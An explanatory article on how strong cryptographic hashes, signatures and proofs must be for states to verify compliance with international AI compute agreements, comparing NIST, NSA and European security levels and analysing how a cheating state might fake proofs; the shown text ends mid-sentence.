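# Security levels of treaty verification cryptography against state computing budgets

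## What a security level measures and what a treaty proof relies on

Cryptography lets one party check another's claim without trusting them, and often without seeing the data behind the claim. Banking, web browsing and software updates all depend on it. Researchers have proposed that states that distrust each other use the same tools to check compliance with an agreement on artificial intelligence, such as a limit on the computing used to train a model. One state (the prover) would submit evidence that its data centres kept to the limit, and another state or an international inspectorate (the verifier) would check it.

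Almost all of this evidence could be faked by someone with enough computing power to produce a false signature or proof that still passes every check. This hardly matters to a bank customer, because thieves have small budgets, but states have large budgets, chip supplies and professional codebreakers. Anyone who designs or judges a verification scheme therefore needs to know how much computing a state would need to pass a false proof of compliance, and whether the state could obtain that much.

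### Counting in bits

Cryptographers express the amount of computation needed to break a system as a security level in bits. A level of k bits means the best known attack needs about 2^k basic operations to be likely to succeed. A basic operation is something like testing one key.

An attacker might settle for a small chance of success, so the full definition divides the time an attack takes by its chance of success. *Security Considerations*, a chapter in an online book about proof systems for the Ethereum blockchain, defines 128-bit security as requiring that t/ε be at least 2^128 for any attacker who spends time t and succeeds with probability ε. Against a 100-bit scheme, a state that can perform 2^60 operations has a chance of about 2^-40, or one in a trillion.

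Each added bit of security doubles the work needed to break a scheme, and ten bits multiply it by 1,024. Suppose that one machine tests a billion possibilities a second and that a state runs a million such machines continuously. Together they perform about 2^75 tests a year. At that rate, breaking an 80-bit scheme would take about 38 years and breaking a 112-bit scheme about 165 billion years. Forty times more hardware would cut the first figure to about a year but make no practical difference to the second. The choice between 80 and 112 bits can therefore decide whether a scheme works at all.

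The count depends on what one operation costs the attacker, which varies with the hardware and memory it needs. For this reason, *GAUGE* (2026), a framework for measuring cryptographic security, makes the attacker's cost model an explicit part of the measurement. The count also depends on the best known attack, so discovering a better one immediately lowers the security level, even though the scheme is unchanged.

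### Computational and statistical security

Everything so far concerns computational security, which holds because an attack would take too much computing. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, explains that modern cryptography mostly relies on this kind of security, so adversaries could break a system in principle, but would need hundreds or thousands of years with foreseeable technology.

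Statistical security holds against any amount of computing, except for a small fixed chance of failure. *Quantum Security of Cryptographic Primitives* (2017) defines a statistically secure object as one that behaves almost identically to an ideal object that no attacker can defeat.

Random inspection is the easiest example, because a bigger supercomputer does not help a state that cannot predict what will be inspected. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that inspectors examine a random sample of a state's AI chips for traces of forbidden training, and calculated how many chips they would need to examine for a 90% chance of catching a large run. The remaining 10% chance of escape may be tolerable, because each attempt is an actual violation that risks exposure. It would be far too high in a computational scheme, where the attacker could keep trying in private.

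A check described as "statistical" may be weak. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) uses the word for checks that take little computation, such as replaying parts of a training run, and contrasts them with cryptographic guarantees. A check's strength depends on its chance of failure, the number of tries a cheater gets and the cost of each try.

### Hash functions and collisions

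A hash function turns any data, from a message to a trained model, into a short fingerprint of fixed length. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single character gives a completely different fingerprint. Nobody should be able to recover the data from the fingerprint.

A collision is two different inputs with the same hash. Collisions must exist, since there are far more possible inputs than hashes, so security depends on how hard they are to find. An attacker who wants to match one particular 256-bit hash has to try about 2^256 inputs. Finding any matching pair is much easier, for the same reason that a group of 23 people probably contains two with the same birthday: 23 people form 253 pairs, and any of them could match. Likewise, q hashes form about q²/2 pairs, and each pair of n-bit hashes matches with probability 2^-n, so a match becomes likely once q is around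 2^(n/2). A 256-bit hash therefore gives 128 bits of security against collisions.

A state cheating on a treaty may write both documents itself, so the easier attack, finding any two documents that share a hash, is often the relevant one. The state could prepare many versions of a training record that show compliance and many that show a violation, differing in trivial details, until one of each shared a hash. The chance of success grows roughly with the square of the number of hashes computed, so a state that can compute only a thousandth of the necessary hashes has about a millionth of the chance.

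### Commitments and signatures

A commitment fixes data now so that its owner can later reveal it, or prove something about it, but cannot change it. The simplest kind is a hash. The prover files the hash of a training record today. When the prover reveals the record next year, the verifier hashes it and checks that the result matches the filed hash. To be able to reveal small parts of a large record, the prover builds a Merkle tree by hashing each part, then hashing the hashes in pairs until only one is left, and files the last remaining hash. With a billion parts, the prover can reveal any one of them by showing the part and about 30 hashes from the tree.

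A commitment must bind the prover to the data and hide the data until the prover chooses to reveal it. A hash alone hides guessable data badly, because a verifier who suspects one of a thousand known datasets can hash all thousand and look for a match. The prover therefore hashes the data together with a long random number. Attacks on binding and hiding also have different deadlines. A state that wants to use a collision to swap records must find it before filing the hash, whereas an adversary who wants to read the hidden data can keep working for as long as the data is worth reading.

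A digital signature shows who issued a piece of data. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but making one requires the private key. Computing the private key from the public key should be too hard to do in practice. Attacks usually take much less work than guessing the key, so a key's security level is usually lower than its length. For example, a 256-bit key of the common elliptic-curve type gives about 128 bits of security. An attacker who computes the private key can sign anything in the owner's name.

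### Interactive and non-interactive proofs

Commitments and signatures fix what the prover claimed and who claimed it. A cryptographic proof shows that a computation on the committed data produced the claimed result, and a zero-knowledge proof does so without revealing anything else. *ZKBoost* (2026) builds zero-knowledge proofs of training for a family of decision-tree models. For such a proof to be sound, it requires that anyone who produces a valid proof must know a dataset and a model that the stated training procedure derives from that dataset.

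In an interactive proof the inspector sends fresh random challenges and the prover answers them. The sumcheck method, which Xia and colleagues found in most provers for large models, is a good example, since the matrix multiplications inside a neural network are long sums. It reduces a claim about a sum of 2^n terms to n short rounds:

1. The prover sends a short polynomial that describes the sum with one variable left open.
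2. The inspector checks that the polynomial agrees with the current claim, then picks a random number from a large set called a field.
3. The value of the polynomial at that number becomes the next claim.

After n rounds, one value is left to check against the committed data. A prover who starts from a false total has to send a false polynomial at some point. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so the prover can escape detection only if the random number in some round is one of those points. The soundness error, the chance that one attempt to prove a false statement is accepted, is therefore at most n × d divided by the size of the field.

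Take 30 rounds, degree 2 and a 31-bit field, the smallest size that Xia and colleagues list. The error is about one in 36 million. Against an inspector who sends live challenges this is rather good. The state gets one attempt, a failure exposes it, and computing power does not help. (The last check still relies on the commitment, which usually brings a computational assumption back in.)

Live sessions are awkward for a treaty with thousands of filings, and they convince only the inspector who took part. A non-interactive proof is a single file that anyone can check at any time. The usual way to make one is the Fiat–Shamir method, in which the prover computes each challenge by hashing its previous messages. *Device-Independent-Quantum-Randomness-Enhanced Zero-Knowledge Proof* (2021) points out the weakness: the hash function is public and deterministic, so it creates no randomness, and the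 prover can run it alone.

A cheating prover can therefore change a detail and hash again until a favourable challenge comes up, without anyone seeing the failed attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then n attempts succeed with probability up to p × n. The sumcheck example's error of one in 36 million is respectable when an inspector is present to issue the challenges, but it is worthless here because a cheater needs around a billion hashes, which take one second on a machine that computes a billion a second. Designers who use small fields therefore have to draw the challenges from a much larger set.

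A complete proof system combines several of these parts, and its security level is that of the weakest one. *Security Considerations* gives the example of a system in which most components reach 128 bits but a single 110-bit step can lower the whole system to 110 bits.

### Where the tools sit in proposals for AI agreements

In Shavit's design, firmware on each AI chip interrupts it at random moments to take and hash a snapshot of the part of the neural network in its memory. The chip stores the hash, or signs it with a private key and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The prover keeps a transcript of each training run, including its data, settings and intermediate results, and reports hashes of the transcript. A cluster of computers that both sides trust later reruns selected segments and compares the results with the transcript. Shavit also suggested that chips log a hash of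 the planned data and settings before training starts, so that the prover cannot invent a transcript afterwards to fit a snapshot.

An enormous number of inputs match the logged hash of a network's weights. Shavit describes the original weights as the only match, which holds in practice only if finding another takes too much computation. The security level of the hash function has to guarantee that it does.

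Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe the same tools for a wider range of agreements. Individual machines would sign data with their own keys, a registry would track the chips, and states would commit to models and records by hashing them. For the most demanding cases, they suggest using several different hash functions in parallel, so that a cheater would have to defeat all of them on the same data. They expect that some algorithms will need replacing because of quantum computers, but that this will cost little compared with the AI systems.

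*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. The on-chip layer relies most on cryptography. In this layer, a chip runs only approved system software, holds a private key, and signs certificates that record which code and data produced a model. Other layers use network taps and power sensors, and three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work).

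None of these proposals fixes a security level. Shavit calls for a publicly agreed hash function without naming one. The nearest thing to a level in that design is the term "F-hard", which describes a checking protocol if faking a training transcript that reliably passes takes at least F time. Shavit gives F no value, and notes that existing methods for checking transcripts are heuristic and that researchers have already fooled some of them. Neither the cryptography section of Harack and colleagues nor the account of on-chip verification by Baker and colleagues gives a figure in bits. This is understandable in papers about architecture, but it leaves open which attacks are within a state's computing budget.

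A formal security proof does not necessarily close it either. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, record a training run in a signed chain of hashes and replay random steps to catch false ones. Their analysis assumes a cheater who is limited to "polynomial time" and cannot find collisions. Polynomial time describes how an attack's cost grows as keys get longer. It does not tell a treaty drafter how long a key must be to withstand a particular budget. (They wrote for researchers who want to trust each other's results, where the assumption is reasonable.)

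A security level in bits also measures only how hard the cryptography is to break by computation. A state that can extract a signing key from a chip on its own territory doesn't need to compute it, whatever the key's security level. Baker and colleagues report that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security hardware. Shavit accepts that a prover could tamper with the chips it holds, and relies on physical inspection to detect the tampering.

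Proving time limits the role of proofs for now. Xia and colleagues report that a data-centre processor needs two to four minutes to prove one fine-tuning step of a model with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, a month of training would need about 83 years of proving on the same hardware. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves only the value that a stated objective, such as a loss function, takes for a committed model on given test data. A realistic scheme would probably use hashes, signatures and random replay for most of the work, and proofs for selected claims.

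### An invented treaty

In a hypothetical treaty with invented numbers, two states cap the computing used in any one training run. A million AI chips each hold a signing key. The states file 10,000 non-interactive proofs a year for 20 years, 200,000 in all. Each committed record must stay secret for 30 years after filing, so a record filed in the treaty's last year needs protection until year 50.

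| Target | What a hostile state needs | What success buys |
|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | A collision, before filing | One record it can swap for another |
| A chip's signing key | The private key, computed from the public one | False logs from one chip |
| The key that signs the chips' firmware | The same | Chips that accept software without honest logging |
| Non-interactive proof | Enough private attempts | One false claim of compliance |
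| Secrecy of a committed record | A way to recover the data within 30 years | The other side's secrets |
| Random inspection | Luck; computing does not help | One undetected violation |

A cheater gains much more from breaking some keys than others. Shavit's figures imply that a run of about 1.3 × 10^26 operations within a month needs some 49,000 chips of the NVIDIA H100 class, so one stolen chip key hides almost nothing. A broken firmware key could affect all million chips. If each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average, inspectors would need to sample roughly 600 chips a year, by Shavit's formula, for a 90% chance of catching such a run within 30 days. That number stays the same however much computing the cheater buys. Every other row in the table needs a security level, and the level required depends partly on how many attempts the cheater gets.

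## Start from the official minimum levels

Treaty drafters can start from the minimum security levels that governments already publish. The best known come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes cryptographic rules for the federal government's unclassified data. Many companies and other governments also follow them. NIST grades methods at 80, 112, 128, 192 and 256 bits. It no longer allows 80 bits for protecting new data, requires at least 112 today, and has long planned to raise that minimum to 128 in 2031.

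### How NIST arrived at its scale

The steps come mostly from symmetric ciphers, which use one secret key to encrypt and decrypt. If a cipher has no flaw, an attacker has no faster attack than trying every key, so the security level equals the key length. AES, NIST's standard cipher since 2001, takes keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits, which gives the upper three steps.

The 112-bit step comes from an older cipher, triple DES, which encrypts three times with three 56-bit keys, or 168 bits in total. An attacker who has a message and its encrypted form can undo the last two encryptions with every possible pair of keys, about 2^112 pairs, and look for a result that matches one of the 2^56 possible first encryptions of the message. The other 56 bits of key therefore add almost no security. A version of triple DES with only two different keys provides at most 80 bits of security.

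RSA with 1,024-bit keys and SHA-1, a 160-bit hash function, were also at the 80-bit level. RSA is a public-key method that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. NIST published its first schedule for retiring weak methods in January 2011 and stopped allowing new 80-bit signatures after 2013.

Barker and Barker (2025), in *Recommendation for Key Management*, give the current equivalents:

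| Security level | Symmetric cipher | RSA or Diffie–Hellman key | Elliptic-curve key | Hash, against collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 bits or less | Two-key triple DES | 1,024 bits | 160–223 bits | SHA-1 (160 bits) |
| 112 bits | Three-key triple DES | 2,048 bits | 224–255 bits | 224 bits |
| 128 bits | AES-128 | 3,072 bits | 256–383 bits | 256 bits |
| 192 bits | AES-192 | 7,680 bits | 384–511 bits | 384 bits |
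| 256 bits | AES-256 | 15,360 bits | 512 bits or more | 512 bits |

(Diffie–Hellman is a method by which two parties agree on a secret key over an open line.)

Elliptic-curve keys, like hashes, are twice as long as the level, because the best general attack on an n-bit key also takes about 2^(n/2) steps. RSA keys have to grow much faster, since factoring methods exploit the structure of the numbers. For sizes that the table omits, Barker and Barker refer to a formula in NIST's guidance for testing cryptographic products. It estimates the level of an L-bit RSA key as

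(1.923 × (L ln 2)^(1/3) × (ln(L ln 2))^(2/3) − 4.69) / ln 2.

A 2,048-bit key works out to 110 bits of security and a 3,072-bit key to 132. The round numbers in the table are therefore accurate only to within a few bits, so a margin of two or three bits may not be meaningful.

The hash column applies only where collisions matter. For uses in which a collision does not help the attacker, such as a message authenticator computed with a secret key, Barker and Barker rate the same 256-bit hash at 256 bits. The collision figure applies to a treaty commitment because the state may write both documents with the same hash. Using the 256-bit figure by mistake would double the stated security level from 128 bits and overstate the work of an attack by a factor of 2^128.

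NIST has also come to doubt that one number can describe every method. Barker and Barker write that advances in factoring and elliptic-curve attacks, and the prospect of quantum computers, have called the single figure into question. For post-quantum methods, NIST instead uses five categories, each defined by an attack that should be no harder than breaking the method:

- Category 1: searching for a 128-bit AES key
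- Category 2: finding a collision in a 256-bit hash
- Category 3: searching for a 192-bit AES key
- Category 4: finding a collision in a 384-bit hash
- Category 5: searching for a 256-bit AES key

Categories 1 and 2 would both count as 128 bits on the old scale, but NIST ranks the collision search in category 2 as harder than the key search in category 1. RSA and elliptic-curve methods fall short of even category 1 at any key size, because a quantum computer could break them with far less effort than an AES key search. The signature standard ML-DSA has versions for categories 2, 3 and 5. ML-KEM, which sets up shared secret keys, has versions for categories 1, 3 and 5.

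### Drafts, final rules and dates

Two of the three NIST documents that matter here are still drafts. Barker and Barker published a proposed sixth revision of Special Publication (SP) 800-57 Part 1 on 5 December 2025, and NIST took comments until 5 February 2026. Barker and Roginsky (2024) drafted a third revision of its companion, SP 800-131A, *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths*, which contains the approval dates. NIST announced no final version of either on its *News & Updates* page between late June and 22 October 2026. Until NIST finishes them, Revision 5 of SP 800-57 Part 1 and Barker and Roginsky's 2019 version of SP 800-131A remain in force.

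Barker and Roginsky kept the old plan for ciphers and hash functions, which would move to 128-bit security on 1 January 2031. This would change little for ciphers, since NIST already disallows encryption with triple DES, but it would end new use of SHA-1 and the 224-bit hash functions. Signatures and key establishment based on RSA or elliptic curves would no longer have to move to 128 bits. Barker and Roginsky saw no imminent danger to these methods at 112 bits and preferred that everyone change systems once, straight to post-quantum methods. They still advised prudent users to consider moving to 128 bits.

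NIST published the third document, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (IR 8547; Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), in final form on 27 October 2026. It sets the timetable for replacing public-key methods that a quantum computer could break. According to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026), NIST will deprecate these methods after 2030, which means that users may keep using them at their own risk, and disallow them after 2035.

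The final timetable is stricter than Barker and Roginsky's. They listed signatures with at least 128 bits of security as acceptable with no end date, but noted that the quantum transition would affect them. Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, reports that the deprecation after 2030 covers RSA and elliptic curves at all approved key sizes, so choosing a longer RSA key no longer delays deprecation.

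Executive Order 14412, which President Trump issued in June 2026, requires the most sensitive federal systems to use post-quantum key establishment by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031 (Coker, 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*). Key establishment is more urgent because an adversary can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once a quantum computer exists. *Roadmap to Quantum Transition* (gHale, 2026) traces the older 2035 target for all federal systems to National Security Memorandum 10.

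Most of this does not affect symmetric ciphers and hashes. Regenscheid (2026) states in slides on NIST's plans that approved symmetric methods with at least 128 bits keep their approval.

### What states require for their own secrets

NIST's documents exclude national security systems, such as those that carry classified or military data. The National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, publishes a list of algorithms for these systems called the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite (CNSA). NSA's *Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite and Quantum Computing FAQ* sets out version 1.0. Version 2.0 consists of quantum-resistant algorithms. Stern (2026) lists the main ones and expects no major revisions to the suite during the transition.

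| Purpose | NIST's floor today | CNSA 1.0 | CNSA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | AES-128 | AES-256 | AES-256 |
| Hashing | 224 bits | SHA-384 | SHA-384 or SHA-512 |
| Key establishment | 2,048-bit RSA or 224-bit curve | 3,072-bit RSA or Diffie–Hellman, or 384-bit curve | ML-KEM-1024 (category 5) |
| Signatures | 2,048-bit RSA or 224-bit curve | 3,072-bit RSA or 384-bit curve | ML-DSA-87 (category 5) |

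The NSA requires 256-bit AES keys at every classification level (NSA, 2024). It deprecated CNSA 1.0 in 2025, and *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports a CNSA 2.0 deadline of 1 January 2027.

European agencies set a single general standard closer to 128 bits. In its technical guideline TR-02102, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) aims for 120 bits of security, with RSA keys of at least 3,000 bits and elliptic curves of at least 250 bits. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, asks for 128-bit symmetric keys and 256-bit hashes, and accepts 2,048-bit RSA only until the end of 2030. Both agencies recommend hybrid schemes, which combine a post-quantum method with a conventional one so that an attacker has to break both.

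China and Russia have designed their own algorithms. China's public standards are the SM2 signature on a 256-bit curve, the 256-bit hash SM3 and the cipher SM4 with a 128-bit key. All three provide about 128 bits of security by NIST's method of counting. Russia's Kuznyechik cipher has a 256-bit key, and its Streebog hash and national signature standard come in 256-bit and 512-bit versions. Chinese law reserves the SM family for information that is not a state secret, and treats the cryptography that protects state secrets as secret too. The United States also has unpublished algorithms.

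The United States requires higher security levels for itself than for the public, so a rival might conclude that the NSA can break 112-bit or 128-bit methods and wants everyone else to keep using them. CNSA 1.0 is evidence against the broadest version of this idea. It accepts 3,072-bit RSA, which NIST rates at 128 bits, alongside a curve rated at 192 bits and a cipher rated at 256. The NSA would be unlikely to have accepted RSA at that size if it thought a foreign state could perform 2^128 operations.

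The suspicion that the NSA knows of an attack on particular curves is harder to dismiss. Until 2015 the agency accepted 256-bit curves for data classified as Secret. It then withdrew them but allowed 3,072-bit RSA, which has the same security rating. That year, the prominent elliptic-curve cryptographers Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes examined the possible explanations, including a secret attack, but could not determine which was right. Prompted by an NSA advisory of December 2026, Garrett (2026) offers a more innocent explanation for such gaps in *What do we do with keys?*: the agency usually recommends one algorithm in each broad family, so leaving another out does not mean that it is insecure.

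An agency that knew of an attack would probably choose longer keys for itself, but so would one that knew of none, if it had to keep secrets for decades and could handle the extra computation. A rival therefore learns little from the gap between the agency's own key length and the one it proposes for the treaty. Proposing 128 bits for a treaty while requiring 256 at home is still awkward for a negotiator, and the simplest remedy is to set the treaty's level no lower than any party's published requirement for its own secrets.

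For signatures, this would take little storage. If each of the invented treaty's million chips signs one snapshot every ten days, they produce about 36.5 million signatures a year. An ML-DSA-87 signature takes about 4,600 bytes, by Regenscheid's figures, so a year's signatures would fill about 170 gigabytes, less than many laptops hold.

Agreeing on the algorithms may be harder than agreeing on the security level, since each side may suspect a hidden weakness in the other's designs. Harack and colleagues suggest hashing with several functions in parallel, which reduces this problem. If a commitment consists of a SHA-384 hash and an SM3 hash of the same record, breaking it is at least as hard as breaking the stronger of the two.

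### Cryptography already at work in nuclear verification

Arms control has used cryptography for decades to guard against cheating by the host state. In the 1970s, Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories in the US, began working on seismic stations that would detect forbidden nuclear tests. The instruments would sit in a borehole on the host's territory, in a casing that revealed tampering. But the host could still interfere with the communication line and replace the signal of an explosion with a recording of a quiet day.

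Encrypting the data would stop this, but then the host could not tell whether the station was also sending out military secrets. Simmons considered sending the data in the clear, followed by a short authenticator computed with a secret key. The host could then read the data but could not alter it undetected. However, the monitoring state also held the key, so it could forge data showing an explosion, and no third country could tell which side was lying. Public-key signatures solved most of this problem, because third countries could check the data without holding the secret key. If equipment from several parties signs the same data, no single party can forge it.

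Simmons also discovered that a signature can carry a hidden message. Many signature methods include a random number, and whoever builds the device can choose that number to encode a few bits. This mattered for a late-1970s proposal to put a sensor in each missile silo that would report only whether the silo was occupied. Ten hidden bits are enough to identify one silo among 1,000, so an attacker would know where to aim. The same trick could leak information from an AI data centre through the signatures on its chip logs, and a higher security level would not prevent it.

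The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization runs a worldwide network of seismic and other sensors, whose stations sign their data before sending it. Its data format, CD-1.1, provided for the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), which at that time used 1,024-bit keys. NIST's table puts DSA with keys of that size in the 80-bit row. Barker and Roginsky's draft disallows new DSA signatures at every key size, so monitoring equipment can evidently stay in use longer than the algorithm it was built for.

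Even an 80-bit key was less exposed there than it would be in an AI agreement. Stations in other countries record the same tremors, so a forged signal from one station would not match theirs. The data also reach Vienna soon after the event, so a host that computed the key years later could not change what the organisation had already stored. A report on a training run usually has no independent recording to check it against.

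The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, relies on a similar mixture. Its electronic seals close a loop of optical fibre around a container or door and log every opening. Its surveillance cameras sign and encrypt their images inside housings that reveal tampering. Inspectors return to examine the equipment and compare its records with the plant's material accounts, so a host that forged a camera's signature would still have to deceive the inspectors.

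### Where the guidance does not fit a treaty

NIST wrote its levels for a government that protects its own data. Barker and Roginsky leave the choice of level to the data's owner, which makes sense when a mistake harms the owner. Under a treaty, a leak of the training records harms the inspected state, which owns them, but a false commitment, signature or proof harms the verifier. The inspected state should therefore have the final say on the level that protects secrecy, and the verifier should have the final say on the levels that prevent cheating.

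The word "deprecated" causes a similar problem. A federal agency can weigh the risk of a deprecated method and decide whether to keep using it. Two rival states may weigh that risk differently, and a state that hopes to cheat will accept a risk that falls on the other. A treaty should either allow a method or forbid it from a stated date.

NIST's view that 112-bit signatures are in no imminent danger also doesn't fully cover treaty use, because it concerns the near future and users who can change methods if the outlook worsens. Under a treaty, the inspected state may have to agree to the change, and if it has found a way to break the old method, it has a strong reason to delay.

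Once a signature method is too weak, anyone who breaks it can produce a signature that appears to date from the years when it was safe. Barker and Roginsky advise treating old signatures made with such a method as invalid, even if they pass the check, unless other evidence, such as a trusted log, shows that they are unaltered. In the invented treaty, a state that computed an old chip key in year 15 could sign a new set of logs for year 3 that show no violation. The verifier can detect this if it has kept its own copy of every log, or at least a hash of it, from the day the log was due. The hash function must still be secure.

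If the invented treaty began in 2027, its last filings would come in 2046 and would have to stay secret until 2076. NIST would disallow RSA and elliptic-curve methods after 2035, with eleven years of filings still to come. EconoTimes reports that NIST expects the move to post-quantum methods to take 10 to 20 years across deployed technology. A treaty that started with the old methods would have to begin replacing them almost at once, so requiring ML-KEM and ML-DSA from the first day makes more sense, perhaps in a hybrid with a conventional method. Ciphers and hashes should start with at least 128 bits of security, the minimum NIST plans for 2031.

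The parts of a scheme also have to match in strength. Barker and Barker give the example of ML-DSA-87, a category 5 signature, used with a 256-bit hash. The combination provides only 128 bits of security, because a signature on one record is also valid for any other record with the same hash. A treaty that copied the signature from CNSA 2.0 but kept SHA-256 for its chip logs would use longer signatures without getting their full protection.

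NIST's tables also have no row for non-interactive proofs. They cover the hash function that produces a proof's challenges, but not the chance that a false proof passes on each attempt. If a treaty required only "NIST-approved algorithms at 128 bits", a state could meet that requirement with the sumcheck proof over a 31-bit field, which a cheater can defeat with about a billion hashes.

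## Work out what a cheater must compute, how often and by when

A security level gives the work that one attack needs. Whether a state can manage that work also depends on how much time it has, whether anyone sees it fail and how many targets would suit it equally well. Drafters should therefore list the attacks before they choose any numbers. For each hash, key or proof in the treaty, they can ask:

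1. What false claim does the attacker want accepted, or what secret does it want to read?
2. What must it compute?
3. When can it start, and when does success stop being useful?
4. Does anyone see a failed attempt?
5. How many targets would do equally well, and can one computation test them all?
6. What is one success worth, and does it make the next one cheaper?

### Four attacks on the invented treaty

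The invented treaty has a million chips with signing keys, 200,000 proofs filed between 2027 and 2046, and records that must stay secret for 30 years after filing.

Suppose a state trains a model above the cap and wants a proof that it stayed below. It can test false proofs on its own computers and file only one that passes, so nobody else sees the failed attempts. It has to finish by the filing date, but it can start years earlier if it planned the violation. Each successful proof hides one violation, and the next false proof takes just as much computation.

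To prepare two data sets with the same commitment, the state must find a collision before it files the hash. This search is also private and, as *128 bits of security* explains, needs little memory. The attacker hashes a value, hashes the result and continues until the values start to repeat in a loop, so it doesn't have to store every hash. The collision is between the last value before the loop and the last value in it, which both hash to the loop's first value. A cheating state could turn each hash into the next data set, and use the hash's last bit to choose whether that data set shows a compliant run or a violation. About half of all collisions would then pair a compliant data set with a violating one.

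A chip's public key is available to everyone, so a state can spend as long as it likes computing the private key. But if the verifier keeps its own copy of every log, the state must succeed before the false log is due. Once it has the key, the state can sign any number of false logs from that chip. Bernstein (2015), in *Break a dozen secret keys, get a million more for free*, criticises security estimates that overlook this. Breaking a 1,024-bit RSA key takes a lot of computation, but each forgery after that takes little more than an ordinary signature.

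The same can happen without a public key. An early specification of UMAC, a method for authenticating messages with a shared secret key, stated that an attacker who tried 2^60 forgeries would probably succeed once. Bernstein estimates that at least 2^58 of them would succeed, because a few lucky forgeries reveal enough about the key to make the rest easy.

The fourth attack is on committed secrets, and the attacker is the verifier or a third country. It can start on the day it receives a commitment or records an encrypted transmission, and it has until 2076 to break the last filings. The owner cannot protect the secrets by changing keys later, because the attacker already has a copy of the commitment or transmission.

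Bernstein argues against accepting a lower security level where an attack would cost more than it gains, which he calls the "attacker economist" approach. Attackers sometimes go ahead with uneconomical attacks, and users are bad at predicting what a forgery will lead to. In a treaty, the harm to the other side may also be much larger than the cheater's gain. Estimating the value of a successful attack still helps in deciding which targets, such as the firmware key, need the most protection.

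### The same soundness error in public and in private

A soundness error of 2^-40 is plenty of protection for an interactive proof, because a cheating state has about one chance in a trillion of passing a false proof each time it faces an inspector. Even if the state cheated in all 200,000 filings and the inspectors let it continue after every failure, the chance of at least one false proof passing would be about one in 5.5 million.

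In a non-interactive proof, the same error invites about 2^40 private attempts. If an attempt costs one hash, a machine with the speed of a modern Bitcoin miner, 200 trillion hashes a second (200 TH/s), needs about 5 milliseconds. (An actual miner can only hash Bitcoin data, but a state could order similar chips for its own purpose.)

Attema, Fehr and colleagues (2026), in *The Fiat–Shamir Transformation of (Γ1, . . . , Γμ)-Special-Sound Interactive Proofs*, give the arithmetic. If the interactive proof has error κ and the cheater computes Q hashes, its chance of success is about

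1 − (1 − κ)^(Q+1),

which is close to (Q + 1) × κ while that product is small. The extra 1 stands for a final guess that the cheater submits without testing it. With κ = 2^-40 and Q = 2^40, the chance is 63%, and 25 milliseconds of hashing would raise it to 99%.

A drafter who wants to keep the chance of a false proof below p against a state that can compute Q hashes must set the error to at most about p/Q. If the state can compute 2^90 hashes and the other side tolerates a chance of 2^-40, the error must be 2^-130. With the live inspector, an error of 2^-40 gave the same protection.

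Designers can also make each attempt take more computation by requiring extra hashing as part of the proof, a technique called grinding. If every attempt needs 2^20 extra hashes, the 5 milliseconds become about an hour and a half.

All this assumes that the cheater has to get lucky in a single attempt. In some proofs with several rounds, it can instead search for a favourable challenge one round at a time. Suppose a proof repeats a weak check four times, and each check has an error of 2^-20. Against a live inspector, the total error is 2^-80. In the non-interactive version, the cheater varies its first message until it gets a favourable first challenge, which takes about 2^20 hashes. It then keeps that message and varies the second. After four rounds, it has computed about 2^22 hashes instead of 2^80.

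In general, Attema and colleagues explain, a proof with μ rounds of challenges can have an error as bad as Q^μ × κ. They prove that a large class of proofs avoids this, so that the error grows only in proportion to Q, however many rounds there are. Block, Garreta and colleagues (2023), in *Fiat-Shamir Security of FRI and Related SNARKs*, prove a similar result for FRI, a component of many hash-based proof systems. Their bound on the cheater's chance has the form

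Q × ε + O(Q² / 2^n),

where ε is the largest error in any single round and n is the length of the hash in bits. The second term is the chance of finding a collision, up to a constant factor. With a 256-bit hash and 2^80 attempts it is around 2^-96, so the proof's own error matters much more.

Block and colleagues also report that some blockchain projects used FRI with at most 80 or 96 bits of interactive security. Either level would be far more than needed with a live inspector. But if the proof is non-interactive, a cheater with 80 bits to overcome may need only about 2^80 hashes, all computed in private. A treaty should therefore always state the security level of the non-interactive version.

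Spot checks of training records have the same weakness if the prover computes the sample itself. In the Merkle tree that Attema and colleagues consider, the prover must open ℓ of n parts at random, so a single bad part escapes with probability 1 − ℓ/n. Suppose a training record has a million parts, 10,000 of them are false, and the inspectors open 1,000. The chance that they miss every false part is about one in 23,000, which would deter most states. But if a hash of the record selects the sample, the state can keep changing the record until the hash selects only honest parts, which takes about 23,000 versions on average. Each version changes a single part and needs about 20 hashes to update the tree and fewer than 100 to compute the sample, so the whole attack takes fewer than three million hashes.

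The remedy is to take the challenge from a source the prover cannot control. Block and colleagues mention public randomness beacons, which publish random numbers that anyone can check later. They know of no large-scale use of beacons for proofs, and warn that values taken from blockchains can be biased and slow to obtain. Two states could make their own beacon. Each would file the hash of a secret random number. Once both hashes were filed, the states would reveal their numbers and combine them into the challenge. Neither could choose the result, although the state that reveals second could refuse to reveal its number if it disliked the outcome.

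The treaty also has to count an abandoned session as a failed attempt. Otherwise, a state that receives an unfavourable challenge can report a power cut and ask for a new challenge.

### Correct for small chances of success

A state might start an attack that will probably fail, particularly if nobody would see the failure. How much computing the attack needs then depends on how the chance of success grows with effort.

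For guessing keys and forging proofs, the chance grows in proportion to the work. A chance p costs about

p × 2^k

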